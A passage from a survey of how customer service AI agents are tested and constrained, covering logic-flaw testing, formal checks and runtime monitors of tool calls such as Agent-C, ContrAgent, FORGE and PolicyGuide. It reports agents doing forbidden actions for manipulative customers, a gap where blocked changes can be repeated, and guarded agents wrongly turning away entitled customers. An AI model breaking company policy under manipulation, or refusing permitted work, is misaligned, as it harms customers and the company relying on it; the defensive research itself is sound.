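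*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) looks for failures that appear only when an agent combines several protocols, much as the TLS bugs appeared when programmers combined modes. It uses TLC with a limit of 12 operations per run, so it can find flaws but can't rule out those that take more operations to appear. *AgentRFC* replays TLC's counterexamples on working software to check whether a flaw in the model also exists in the code.

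### Fixed programs and free choices

These analyses cover the messages that reach an agent and the rules around it, but not which tool call the language model will make. In Lowe's analysis, Alice and Bob follow fixed programs and only the intruder chooses freely, so FDR tries all his choices. A customer agent's tools and back end also follow fixed programs, and analysts can model a dishonest customer who can send any message at any time. But the language model may make any tool call the application offers, and may make a different one in the next run.

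*Lean4Agent* (2026) specifies what must be true before and after each step of a workflow, and verifies that the steps fit together, assuming the model carries them out as specified. This can reveal a badly designed workflow. But the experiments with customer agents found many policy violations, so an analyst can't simply assume that the model follows the company's policy, the way protocol analysts assume that encryption is perfect.

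Another response is to include the real model in the search. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that builds a system's states and moves from the actions a language model proposes, then passes the result to a model checker. The tool works for memoryless tasks, where the model's choice depends only on the current state, but a customer agent's choice depends on the whole conversation, and customers can phrase a request in countless ways. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the number of states is a common obstacle to model checking even for agents' plans. Researchers have also asked language models to verify plans, but the survey warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it.

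The third option is to treat the model like Lowe's intruder and assume it could make any choice. Agentproof does this within the workflow graph by following every path, including some the model would never take. It may therefore report problems that can't occur in practice, but its result doesn't depend on the model behaving well. It does depend on the framework keeping the model to the graph's paths.

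Many customer agents, including those in τ-bench, have no such graph, and the model can call any of its tools at any point. For an agent like the one in the reset example, a search of every possible run would include one where it changes the email address and then requests a reset link. Adding a sentence to the written policy would not remove that run, so the agent could pass only if a tool or the back end refused one of those steps.

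## How do security testers look for workflow flaws in ordinary applications?

Few companies have a formal model of their back end that they could search for forbidden sequences of steps. They rely more on testers, who use a working application in ways its designers did not intend and see whether it stops them. Testers looked for skipped and reordered steps on websites long before companies let language models change accounts, and much of what they learned applies to the software behind a customer agent.

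### Why scanners miss these flaws

Automatic scanners are good at finding places where a program accepts malformed input. In SQL injection, for example, text typed into a form changes the meaning of a database query. In *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010), Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues explain why one tool can find this fault in many applications. The tool needs a list of functions that read input, a list of sensitive operations and a list of functions that check data. It then looks for a path from an input function to a sensitive operation that skips the checking functions.

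A business-logic flaw lets a user misuse an application's intended functions without malformed input. Pellegrino and Balzarotti (2014), in *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*, give the example of a shopping cart where a customer should be able to add the same product several times, but not the same discount code. Both actions reach a scanner as repeated, well-formed requests, but a person who knows what a discount code is for can recognize the repeated code as a fault.

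MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry for workflow flaws, *CWE-841*, covers a product that requires several actions from a user but "does not properly ensure that the actor performs the behaviors in the required sequence". The entry also covers steps that a user omits, interrupts or takes too late. In one example, a file server checks who the user is before it sends a file, but lists the files in a directory for anyone who asks.

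A separate entry, CWE-696, covers a product that performs its own actions in the wrong order. Both entries can apply to a customer agent. Customers deal with the agent as part of the company's product, so an agent that resets a password before checking the customer's identity fits CWE-696. The back end should check the agent's requests as it would any user's, so a back end that accepts the early reset fits the first entry.

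### OWASP's tests and requirements

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free guidance for people who build and test software, including a testing guide with a chapter on business logic. An archived version of the chapter, *Testing for business logic*, describes a three-step login process and raises the question of what happens if a user goes straight from the first step to the third.

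The chapter includes a test for circumvented workflows, WSTG-BUSL-06, which Y-Security's *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* (2026) reproduces. The tester writes misuse cases that try to complete a process without doing the right steps in the right order. According to the guide's text as republished by G5 Cyber Security, the application itself should check that users complete each step in order, without skipping or repeating any.

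OWASP also has a standard that companies can use to verify an application. Version 4 of its *Business Logic Security Requirements* calls for an application to process the steps of a workflow only in order and only for the same user. It also requires the steps to take a realistic human time, which fits customer agents badly because an agent can make several legitimate tool calls in the time a person needs to fill in one form.

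A newer OWASP project lists ten kinds of business-logic abuse, and the list isn't tied to one kind of technology, according to Williams's *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list* (2025). Ivan Novikov, one of the project's leaders, presented the first list in May 2025, according to Wallarm's *OWASP Publishes Business Logic Abuse Top 10* (2025). Novikov is also chief executive of Wallarm, which sells security products for the interfaces between programs, so the company has an interest in drawing attention to such abuse.

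### Shops that accepted the wrong payment

In 2011, Wang, Chen and colleagues published *How to Shop for Free Online*, a study of shops that take payments through PayPal, Amazon or Google. The shop, the payment service and the customer's browser all exchange messages, and neither company sees the whole transaction. The researchers first wrote down the invariant that a checkout should maintain. A shop may mark an item as paid if and only if:

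- the shop owns the item;
- the payment service guarantees a transfer from the customer's account to the shop's;
- the payment is for this item and covers only one of it;
- the amount equals the price.

The researchers found a missing check for nearly every part of this rule. NopCommerce, a popular shop program, checked that an order had a payment but not that the amount matched the price. The retailer JR.com did not recheck the price when the payment was complete. Buy.com accepted proof of payment for one order as payment for another, but the researchers couldn't see its code, so they couldn't tell why.

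Some flaws arose because the shop and the payment service each expected the other to do the checking. A shop might assume that every payment notice it received was for one of its own sales, while the payment service expected the shop to confirm this. A customer agent's designers can make the same mistake if the policy's writers assume that a tool checks ownership and the tool's programmers assume that the model does.

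The researchers placed at least eight orders with real shops, under a lawyer's guidance, then paid what they owed, cancelled the orders or returned the goods. Only one shop noticed a wrong payment, apparently by chance. When the researchers told Buy.com that they had not paid for an item, customer service replied that its records showed a payment. The companies later fixed all the flaws.

Wang and colleagues also translated part of Interspire, another shop program, into a small model with ten functions that a customer could call. They had a verification tool try every sequence of up to six calls. The tool found all the flaws they already knew of, taking about six minutes for each payment method. It also found a simpler version of one attack, which then worked on the real software.

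After repairing the model, the researchers tried to show that no flaws remained. For three of the four payment methods, the tool ran out of memory at seven calls, and with all four methods together, at six. Many of the known attacks needed five or six calls, so the search could go only slightly beyond their length. The researchers recommended keeping the payment methods strictly separate while the shop runs, which would leave fewer combinations to check. A company could similarly give its agent only the tools it needs for the current task.

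### Learning the rules from normal use

Wang and colleagues knew what a checkout should do, but a tester may have no description of the intended process. Felmetsger and colleagues tried to infer one from normal use of an application. Their tool, Waler, records the values of variables during that use and identifies conditions that always held, such as "the user's role is administrator whenever this page runs". It then searches the code for a path on which one of these conditions could fail.

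Many inferred conditions hold only by coincidence. Waler therefore keeps a condition only if the programmer enforced it on at least one path, or if it requires data about the logged-in user to match data in a database request. The second kind can reveal a missing ownership check. In one application, a user should have been able to edit only her own profile, but the code that saved the changes never compared the profile's name with hers.

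Waler produced 67 alerts on 12 applications. Eight were false alarms, and 11 were bugs with no effect on security. The other 48 were security flaws according to the study's table, although its text gives 47. In an online shop called JspCart, for example, four of 45 administrative pages failed to check whether the user was an administrator. This mistake is easy to make when every page must do its own check.

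Eight of the applications were message boards that university students had written for a class. The students had a written description of the program, including its security rules, yet Waler found flaws in six of the eight. Programmers can misapply a rule written in ordinary language too, so moving a rule into code doesn't guarantee the code is right. The advantage of code is that someone can find a missing check and add it once.

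Waler could not detect a check that was missing everywhere. One message board prompted users for a password at login, but no part of its code checked the password, so Waler had nothing to compare. Most workflow rules also require one operation to come before another, which the conditions Waler inferred couldn't directly express.

Even a tool that handled the order of steps might learn the wrong reset rule. In normal use, every reset link goes to the address on the account, so the tool could infer that any address on the account is acceptable and miss the stricter rule about established addresses.

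Researchers now use language models for similar work. *LogicScan* (2026) infers business rules from existing smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and looks for contracts that break those rules. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of flaws it finds, was 85.2%. Inferred rules can help a tester notice omissions, but people still have to decide whether the company meant to follow common practice.

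### Testing a shop from outside

Waler needs the application's source code, but Pellegrino and Balzarotti worked only from the messages between a browser and an online shop. They recorded six normal purchases for each of seven widely used shop programs. Their software looked for patterns in these recordings, such as steps that always came in the same order or happened only once. It then generated tests that repeated, skipped or reordered steps, or mixed values from different customers' sessions.

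To judge the results, they wrote a rule in temporal logic. In slightly simplified notation, for a customer *U*, an item *I* and a shop *S*, it is

*placed*(*S*) → O ( *paid*(*U*, *I*) ∧ *to*(*S*) ∧ O ( *agreed*(*U*, *I*) ∧ *at*(*S*) ) ).

The O means "at some earlier point". If the shop confirms an order, the customer must have paid that shop the item's price, and must have agreed to buy the item there before paying. The rule leaves out parts of Wang and colleagues' invariant that a tester can't see from outside, such as whether the money arrived.

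| Stage | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Generated | 3,145 |
| Ran to the end | 1,892 |
| Broke the rule | 909 |
| Exposed a security flaw | 60 |

The 60 tests revealed ten separate flaws, five of which let a customer pay too little or nothing. Some shops did not check that the payment went to their own account. Others did not tie the proof of payment to a particular order.

In the other 849 violations, the shop told the customer that her order had succeeded, but its internal records were correct. The researchers could tell these cases apart only by inspecting the records by hand. Testers of a customer agent should also check the records, because the agent may say that it changed an address when it did not, or change one without saying so.

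### Accounts with two owners

In *Pre-hijacked accounts*, the closest of these studies to the reset rule, Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022) examined what happens when somebody opens an account with another person's email address. The owner of the address may later try to register, find that an account exists and recover it by setting a new password. If the service has missed a check, the first person can still get in.

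Researchers tested 75 popular services by hand in the first half of 2021, using only accounts they had created themselves. They found 56 instances of the flaws in total, with at least 35 services having one or more.

| What the service should have done | Services tested | Services with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sign out all other sessions after a password reset | 74 | 19 |
| Confirm that one person controls both accounts before merging a password account with a "log in with" account | 54 | 13 |
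| Ask the owner, after a reset, which other addresses, phone numbers and logins to keep | 49 | 12 |
| Cancel unfinished changes of email address after a reset | 72 | 11 |
| Verify an email address that an outside login service had not verified | 3 | 1 |

All five are possible because the service, or the outside login service it trusts, lets someone use an account before that person has shown control of its email address. Many services send a confirmation message but let the account work in the meantime. According to Sudhodanan and Paverd, requiring confirmation before any other action would prevent all five.

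The fourth flaw affects the reset rule even when the link goes to the right person. Suppose the owner resets her password while a stranger's earlier request to change the account's email address is still waiting for confirmation. If the service accepts the confirmation after the reset, it adds the stranger's address to her account, and the next reset link may go there. Software that records which addresses the owner has established therefore needs to discard pending requests made before the reset.

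After showing what an application does, a tester still has to persuade the company that its process should forbid it, and these companies disagreed on whether all of this was wrong. Zoom rated the reports as high severity and fixed the flaws, and LinkedIn began signing out other sessions by default. WordPress.com marked its reports "Not Applicable". Instagram replied that users were responsible for spotting unfamiliar contact details in their profiles. Five years later, thieves used Instagram's support tool to take over accounts.

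The researchers drew the 75 services from the 150 most visited websites and could not test the rest, so the sample is not representative. Popular sites probably spend more than most on preventing account theft, so the researchers expect the flaws to be at least as common on other sites. Many of the services may have fixed their flaws since.

### A benchmark for account recovery

To write misuse cases for account recovery, a tester needs a standard for what a safe recovery requires. NIST's guidelines can serve as one. Their requirements depend on how the account normally checks its owner:

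- If NIST's identity checks were never part of opening the account, as with most shop accounts, the person must use a recovery code, whether saved earlier, sent to her or sent to a trusted contact.
- If the account supports two-factor authentication, she needs two codes obtained by different methods, or one code and a login method that still works. If the provider checked her identity when she enrolled, she can repeat that check instead.
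- Accounts at the highest level of protection may require a biometric comparison with a sample the provider took in person.

NIST's general rules also allow account recovery through one of the provider's agents, but the rule for accounts without an identity check lists only the three kinds of code. On a strict reading, an agent may guide a customer with such an account through recovery but can't skip the code because she seems genuine.

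A code sent by text message or phone call also expires within 10 minutes, and one sent by email within 24 hours. The provider must limit the number of wrong guesses.

NIST requires providers to support at least two electronic notification addresses per account and to send a notice to all of them after a recovery. The notice must explain what to do if the owner didn't request the recovery. A tester can change one address, recover the account, and check whether the owner still receives a notice at the other. The notice may reveal a theft sooner than the six weeks Meta needed, although it doesn't stop the theft.

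Actual practice can be much looser. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) reports on researchers who asked 71 websites for help after losing their second login factor. One website turned off the protection with no further requirements after they said they had also lost their backup codes. Ten others insisted on the original factor or the recovery method the researchers had set up. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) argues that account recovery needs to be as secure as login, since attackers can use recovery to get around login.

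### Testing the tools behind an agent

The methods for testing websites work well on an agent's tools if testers bypass the language model and call the tools directly, so that the wording of a request can't affect the result. They can call the tools in any order and with any account name, much as Wang and colleagues' imaginary shopper could call any of the shop's functions. For the reset rule, a tester would check that the back end refuses to send a link to an address the owner has not established, whether the request comes from the agent, the website or a staff screen.

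Testers of customer agents also have an advantage when the company has a written policy, because it describes how the agent should behave. Felmetsger and colleagues found that such descriptions were almost never available for the applications they considered. Each rule in the policy can become a misuse case. For example, a rule that requires an identity check before a refund suggests testing what happens when the customer skips the check, fails it, or passes it for her own account and then asks about another. The last case matters because OWASP's standard requires the same user to complete all the steps in the right order.

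Testers who work only from the written policy will miss any rule it omits, so an outside benchmark such as NIST's is useful.

### Testing the conversation

Tests of the whole agent prove less because a customer can phrase the same request in countless ways, whereas a website offers a fixed set of forms and buttons. One phrasing may succeed where a hundred others fail. Testers can vary the wording automatically, as Nakash and colleagues did with CRAFT's manipulative customers, but they can't try every conversation.

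An agent that passes a test may also fail it the next time, which is why agent benchmarks use measures such as pass^k. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs of a certain conversation, a single test will miss the fault 95% of the time, and 20 independent tests will all miss it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With a deterministic check in a tool, a tester can repeat the same request from the same starting state and expect the same answer.

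The agent may also combine functions in an order that no screen offered. On a website, honest customers usually take the steps in the intended order, so departures come mainly from attackers, but an agent chooses its own order for every customer. Some of its tools may also come from software built for human staff, and the programmers may have left out checks because they expected trained employees to follow the procedure.

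An agent with ten tools can make a million sequences of six calls (10⁶), before counting variations in account names and other details. Wang and colleagues' verification tool ran out of memory on a model of about this size. Testers can't cover all these sequences through conversation, but they may not need to if each tool checks its own conditions. The reset check has only two states. Whichever calls the agent made earlier, the tester only needs to know whether the back end recorded the right state and refused the link when it should.

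Conversation tests also go out of date more easily. A company that switches to a new model or rewrites its policy has to repeat them, because either change can alter what the agent does. Test results for the tools stay valid as long as the tools and the systems behind them stay the same.

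## Does it help to move the rules from the prompt into code?

Since late 2025, several research groups have published software that checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules before the calls run. In tests with simulated customers, the best of these designs stopped nearly every violation they had a rule for, and agents usually completed about as many tasks as before, or more. The benefit is smaller for steps that happen in the conversation, so some groups use a second language model to guide the agent through them.

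### How Agent-C checks a tool call

Kamath and colleagues published Agent-C in December 2025. A programmer writes the company's rules in a small formal language with five basic forms:

| Form | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | An earlier call to one tool before each call to another | Find the customer before opening an order |
| After | A later call to one tool after each call to another | Close every file after opening it |
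| Seq | A call to one tool and then to another, somewhere in the run | Use a certain resource, then dispose of it |
| Forall | A condition on every call to a tool | Never delete the root folder |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool that meets a condition | Create a certain resource |

The programmer can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". Conditions can refer to a call's inputs, to the results of earlier calls and to stored data. For tools *P* and *Q*, the "before" form means

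∀*t* [ *P*(*t*) ∧ *φ* → ∃*s* < *t* ( *Q*(*s*) ∧ *ψ* ) ].

*P*(*t*) means that the agent calls *P* at step *t*. The rule applies only when the condition *φ* holds, and *ψ* must be true of the earlier call.

The τ-bench shop's rule "authenticate before access" takes this form. *P* opens an order, *Q* finds a customer by email address, *φ* is "true", and *ψ* requires that the search succeeded and that the order belongs to the customer it found.

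The tools' developers supply short, read-only functions that look up stored facts, such as who owns an order. The reset rule would need one that checks whether the owner has established the address the link would go to.

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C takes these steps:

1. It looks up the stored facts that the rules need.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace.
3. It uses a solver to determine whether any continuation of this trace could still satisfy all the rules.
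4. If so, it lets the tool run. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another.

The solver, Z3, is a general program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. It considers possible continuations because an agent that opens a file can still satisfy a rule like "close every file after opening it" by closing the file later. When the agent tries to end the conversation, the solver checks whether the rules allow the run to stop there. Agent-C can't force the model to close the file, so a run with an unmet obligation ends in an error state, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

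If the company runs an open-weight model itself, Agent-C can replace a forbidden call by going back to the start of the tool's name and making the model less likely to choose the same call again. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C sends the whole input again. After a set number of failures, it records an error message that the model receives with its next input.

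In one test, a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles. The agent, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, tried to open the order before identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the tool call, and the agent then found the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange. With DynaGuard's second model as the safeguard instead, the same agent opened the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer.

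### What the 100% covers

Kamath and colleagues ran each agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and on 34 tasks of their own in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With the Agent-C safeguard, both followed the rules in 100% of cases.

Those two averages include the 34 adversarial tasks, where the agents did much worse. On the adversarial shop tasks, unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules only 24% of the time and completed the harmful request 29% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 71% and 4%. On ordinary shop tasks, both models followed the rules more than 90% of the time:

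| Model and tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The gains in each row are only one to five tasks. A run counts as a success only if the agent completed the task and followed the rules, so some of the added successes may be tasks that the unguarded agent also completed, but with a violation. These results are good evidence that Agent-C did not make the two models less useful, but weaker evidence that it made them more useful. The paper's overall success rates also rise slightly (from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5), but they don't match the averages of the separate results.

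The weaker open-weight models improved much more. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 25.5% of the ordinary shop tasks without a safeguard and on 53.3% with Agent-C.

A correct implementation of Agent-C should score 100%, because Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that obeys the formal rules will still obey them after any further call Agent-C allows. The experiments therefore mainly confirm that the software works as designed and that agents can still do their job with it.

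The score covers only rules about tool calls. The trace contains no messages, so Agent-C can't detect whether the agent made up information or gave a subjective recommendation, both of which the shop's policy forbids.

Even for tool calls, the agent may satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. A thief who knows the owner's email address still passes the shop's weak authentication. The customer must also say "yes" before a change, but the model itself records her approval by calling an extra tool, "action_confirmed", so the check also passes if the model records approval by mistake.

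### The same procedure in the prompt and in code

Agent-C's experiments compare an agent that has only a written policy with one that also has a solver. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares a written procedure with code more directly. Its system, ContrAgent, uses contracts that each contain an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's actions. For example, if the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent will issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

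ContrAgent treats each contract as an automaton and updates it with every tool call, much like Schneider's security automata. In one example, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent stops the call before it runs. By default, it sends the agent an explanation and, where possible, the required next step. A company can also have it substitute a safe action or bring in a person.

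The researchers tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, on 40 tasks in each of SOPBench's seven customer service domains. The procedure permits the requested action in some tasks and forbids it in others.

| Where the procedure was | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91% | 32% | None |
| In the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
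| With a second model that judged each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| In ContrAgent's contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The written procedure stopped most forbidden actions, but the agent also turned away many customers who were entitled to help. It completed 87% of permitted requests for tasks with one or two conditions, but only 18% for tasks with ten or more. ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every level of complexity.

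With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the written procedure stopped only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks with ContrAgent, 68% instead of 90%. Code can make up for an agent's poor judgement about what a rule forbids, but completing the permitted tasks still depends on the agent.

SOPBench suits ContrAgent unusually well because it supplies its procedures in a structured form, which the researchers used to build the contracts. A company writing contracts from a few pages of prose would be more likely to make mistakes. Xiao and Liu also work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software that ContrAgent was developed from.

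A second test was less favourable. The researchers replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, including 5,435 in which the agent had done something forbidden. The contracts caught about 75% of these. Almost all the misses were violations the contracts did not cover, and very few came from misreading the trace. ContrAgent's false-alarm rate was below 1% for 19 of the 23 models and at most 4.5% for the rest.

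### Other ways to write the check

Other systems differ mainly in what information their rules can use. An AgentSpec rule specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they fail. Kamath and colleagues rewrote the shop and airline policies as AgentSpec rules and tested them on three open-weight models. Across all tasks, the agents followed the policies 82% of the time with AgentSpec, compared with 74% with DynaGuard and 38% without a safeguard.

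AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the data behind the tools. In one adversarial task, a customer authenticated as herself and then asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. The agent with AgentSpec tried to open the order because it had completed the required lookup. Agent-C also checked who owned the order and refused. AgentSpec's developers might have written better rules for it. In one comparison, using Qwen3-32B on ordinary airline tasks, AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

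Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with the published airline checks from ToolGuard, the system behind the near-miss audit that turns policies into code. The agent's success rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where it should prevent a forbidden change. The share of all airline tasks it passed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 52%.

Winston and colleagues (2026) also check proposed tool calls, but they use a solver, as Agent-C does. Kang and colleagues group this system with ToolGuard because both can use the conversation history but intervene only when the agent proposes a guarded call.

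*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE (called PCAS in an earlier version), which keeps a graph of events instead of a simple list. An edge means that one event may have influenced another, for example because the agent read a document before it wrote an email. The company writes its policy in Datalog, a database language of if-then rules. The rules can block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a confidential file may have influenced it, and allow the same email if only a public document did. FORGE applies the rules to the graph before each action. If one rule allows the action and another denies it, FORGE denies it.

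A rule based only on influence would not distinguish the two runs in the reset example, because both begin with a message from someone the agent hasn't identified, and that message may influence everything the agent does afterwards. FORGE's rules can also use facts from a company's other systems, such as approvals and user roles. The reset rule would need one such fact, that the owner has established the address.

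Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on customer service scenarios and on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents an agent reads. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as rarely with FORGE as with information-flow control, an existing method that restricts where secret or untrusted data can go. Agents completed substantially more of their tasks with FORGE. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's rules can require a step before an action but not a follow-up after it.

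Some commercial products, including Salesforce's and Intercom's, offer simpler checks of the same kind. The companies' documentation describes what these checks can do but doesn't measure how often they prevent a violation.

### When does a verifier have to step in?

A check on tool calls is enough only if the agent's first mistake is always a tool call. To see how often company policies go beyond this, Kang and colleagues sorted every requirement in the three τ²-Bench policies by hand:

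| Policy | Can be checked from the tool call alone | Needs the conversation or an earlier lookup | Must come after another step's outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 14 | 27 | 2 | 43 |
| Shop | 0 | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Phone company | 1 | 22 | 27 | 50 |

The first column counts requirements such as a limit on the number of passengers in a booking. The second includes the rule that a customer must confirm an order's cancellation. The third includes the rule that the agent must check that a bill has changed to "paid" before telling the customer so. Kang and colleagues call the second and third groups procedural. Together, these groups make up 67% of the airline's requirements, 98% of the phone company's and all of the shop's.

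Their theorem states when a verifier can keep a whole procedure valid. Let *G* be the procedure and *P*_G the set of partial runs that the agent can still complete correctly. A first deviation is a pair (*τ*, *e*), where *τ* is a partial run in *P*_G and *e* is an action of the agent that takes the run outside *P*_G. Let *D*_G be the set of all first deviations that can occur, and let *C*_S be those for which a schedule *S* calls the verifier just before the action. The theorem assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake and whose refusals are binding. Such a verifier keeps every run valid if and only if

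*C*_S = *D*_G.

If the schedule of checks misses any step where the agent could first deviate from the workflow, the agent can take that step unchecked, and no later check can make the run valid again.

An agent that breaks the reset rule always deviates first by sending a link, so a check at that point is enough. The phone company's support manual, by contrast, requires the agent to diagnose a fault before telling the customer to change a phone setting, and then to check whether the change worked. If the agent skips the diagnosis, its first deviation is a message to the customer. It might never call a tool that changes the company's data, in which case a check on such calls would never run.

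### A second model that guides the agent

Kang and colleagues designed PolicyGuide, published in August 2026, for procedures like this. A model first turns the written policy into a graph of steps and branches, and the researchers check the graph against the policy. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model, the verifier, identifies which step each of the customer's requests has reached and sends the agent an instruction for the first unfinished step. Ordinary code stores these positions, so they don't depend on either model's memory.

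The researchers compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, their own earlier design, which uses a second model only when the agent proposes a change to the data. GPT-5.4 served as both agent and verifier. These are the shares of tasks that the agent passed in all of four tries:

| Business | Unguarded | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
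| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Average | 42% | 46% | 62% |

Most of the average gain comes from the phone company, which has by far the most rules about the order of steps. The difference at the shop is too small to distinguish from chance, as is the difference between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard at the airline.

To find out what produced the gain, the researchers first removed the verifier and put the graph in the agent's own prompt. On 40 phone company tasks, four-try success was 32.5%, compared with 25.0% for the unguarded agent and 67.5% for the full design. On 40 shop tasks, it was 35.0%, below the unguarded agent's 57.5%. Rewriting a policy more precisely is therefore not enough. The agent did better when a separate program kept track of its progress.

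They then restored the verifier but gave it the original policy instead of the graph. Success on the phone company tasks was 35.0%, so the graph also mattered.

PolicyGuide reduces violations but doesn't prevent them all. With it, the agent followed the phone company's required steps and got the right result in 56% of runs, up from 17.5% without a safeguard. But 52 of the 142 runs that got the right result still broke the prescribed order. Manipulative airline customers got a forbidden change in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard, and 20% without a safeguard.

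PolicyGuide lets an agent immediately repeat an intercepted change, a gap that Kang and colleagues acknowledge and also tested. They forced the agent to repeat an intercepted change ten times at each of 13 points in saved conversations, and all 130 repeats went through. For companies that need stricter control, they suggest keeping the guidance and adding a binding check on the same tools.

### Showing, advising and refusing

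*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures the value of accurate information separately from the value of enforcement. It uses invented procurement projects in which some steps depend on others. The user requests steps out of order, cancels some, and mentions finished steps again without wanting them repeated. The agent should carry out each available step once, when the user requests it.

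The researchers kept the projects and the model the same, and varied only how the agent learned which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. The results for Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning before each reply, were as follows:

| What the agent received | Projects with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist with every message | 55% |
| An instruction for the current request, such as "already done" | 84% |
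| The same instruction, with software that refused wrong steps | 98% |

An accurate record in the prompt helped, but the agent sometimes repeated a step the checklist showed as done. When the model reasoned before each reply, the last two designs no longer differed significantly. Stronger models may therefore get much of the benefit from good instructions alone, at least on tasks like these.

With a correct record and the same refusals in place, even a program that attempted every request and remembered nothing would have scored at least 99%. This helps explain how ContrAgent's agent could do so well on SOPBench, apparently without the procedure in its prompt. It could attempt whatever the customer wanted and let the contracts stop the forbidden actions. That works when a refused attempt does no harm, but a customer may object if the agent promises a refund and then has to withdraw the offer.

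Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from τ²-Bench's airline policy. It raised Qwen3-235B's single-try success from 39% to 54%, but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the agent has to recognise from a cue in ordinary text that a task is due, the smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone. That gate relied on a model to interpret the cue, and when the interpretation was wrong, the gate enforced the mistake.

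### Blocked customers

The gate in that last test shows how enforcement can harm honest customers, and so does ToolGuard. Its airline checks prevented more forbidden changes, but on tasks where the customer was entitled to a change, GPT-5.4's single-try success fell from 43% to 21%. Kang and colleagues don't report how many of these failures came from wrongly blocked calls and how many from the agent giving up after a call was correctly blocked.

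Using a second model to check the agent blocked even more permitted work. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the agent with a model as judge completed only 24% of permitted tasks. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B's success on ordinary shop tasks fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. PolicyGuide avoided this problem on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.4's single-try success on permitted changes rose to 59%, probably because the verifier also gave the agent its next step. However, on the 40 phone company tasks, ten of the 18 failed runs ended because the verifier had the agent transfer the customer to a person, although the policy allowed a repair.

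An exact rule applied to correct data blocks few legitimate requests, but an agent has to know how to continue after a refusal. In SOPBench's health care tasks, ContrAgent's agent completed 83% of permitted requests, compared with 90% without rules. When it was refused, the agent received an explanation and could have tried again, but didn't.

### Delay and labour

The time a safeguard adds depends mostly on whether it uses another language model or makes the agent generate text again:

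| Safeguard | What makes the decision | Extra time per task | Agent and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Automata | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SOPBench |
| AgentSpec | Rules in code | 23% | Qwen3-32B, τ-bench |
| Agent-C | A solver | 44% | Qwen3-32B, τ-bench |
| DynaGuard | A second model | 48% | Qwen3-32B, τ-bench |
| PolicyGuide | A second model with a graph | 445% to 478% | GPT-5.4, τ²-Bench |

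The rows come from three studies with different models and equipment, so only the large differences are meaningful. PolicyGuide lengthened a shop task from 35 seconds to more than three minutes. The verifier ran 7 to 12 times per conversation and cost $0.34 to $0.56, not counting the agent. A company might accept that delay and cost for a disputed bank transaction but not for a question about a delivery date.

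Agent-C also costs more with commercial models because it can't go back to an earlier point in the model's output and has to send the whole input again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B. Resending the input used about 31% more input text on shop tasks and 67% more output, and success fell from 42% to 37%.

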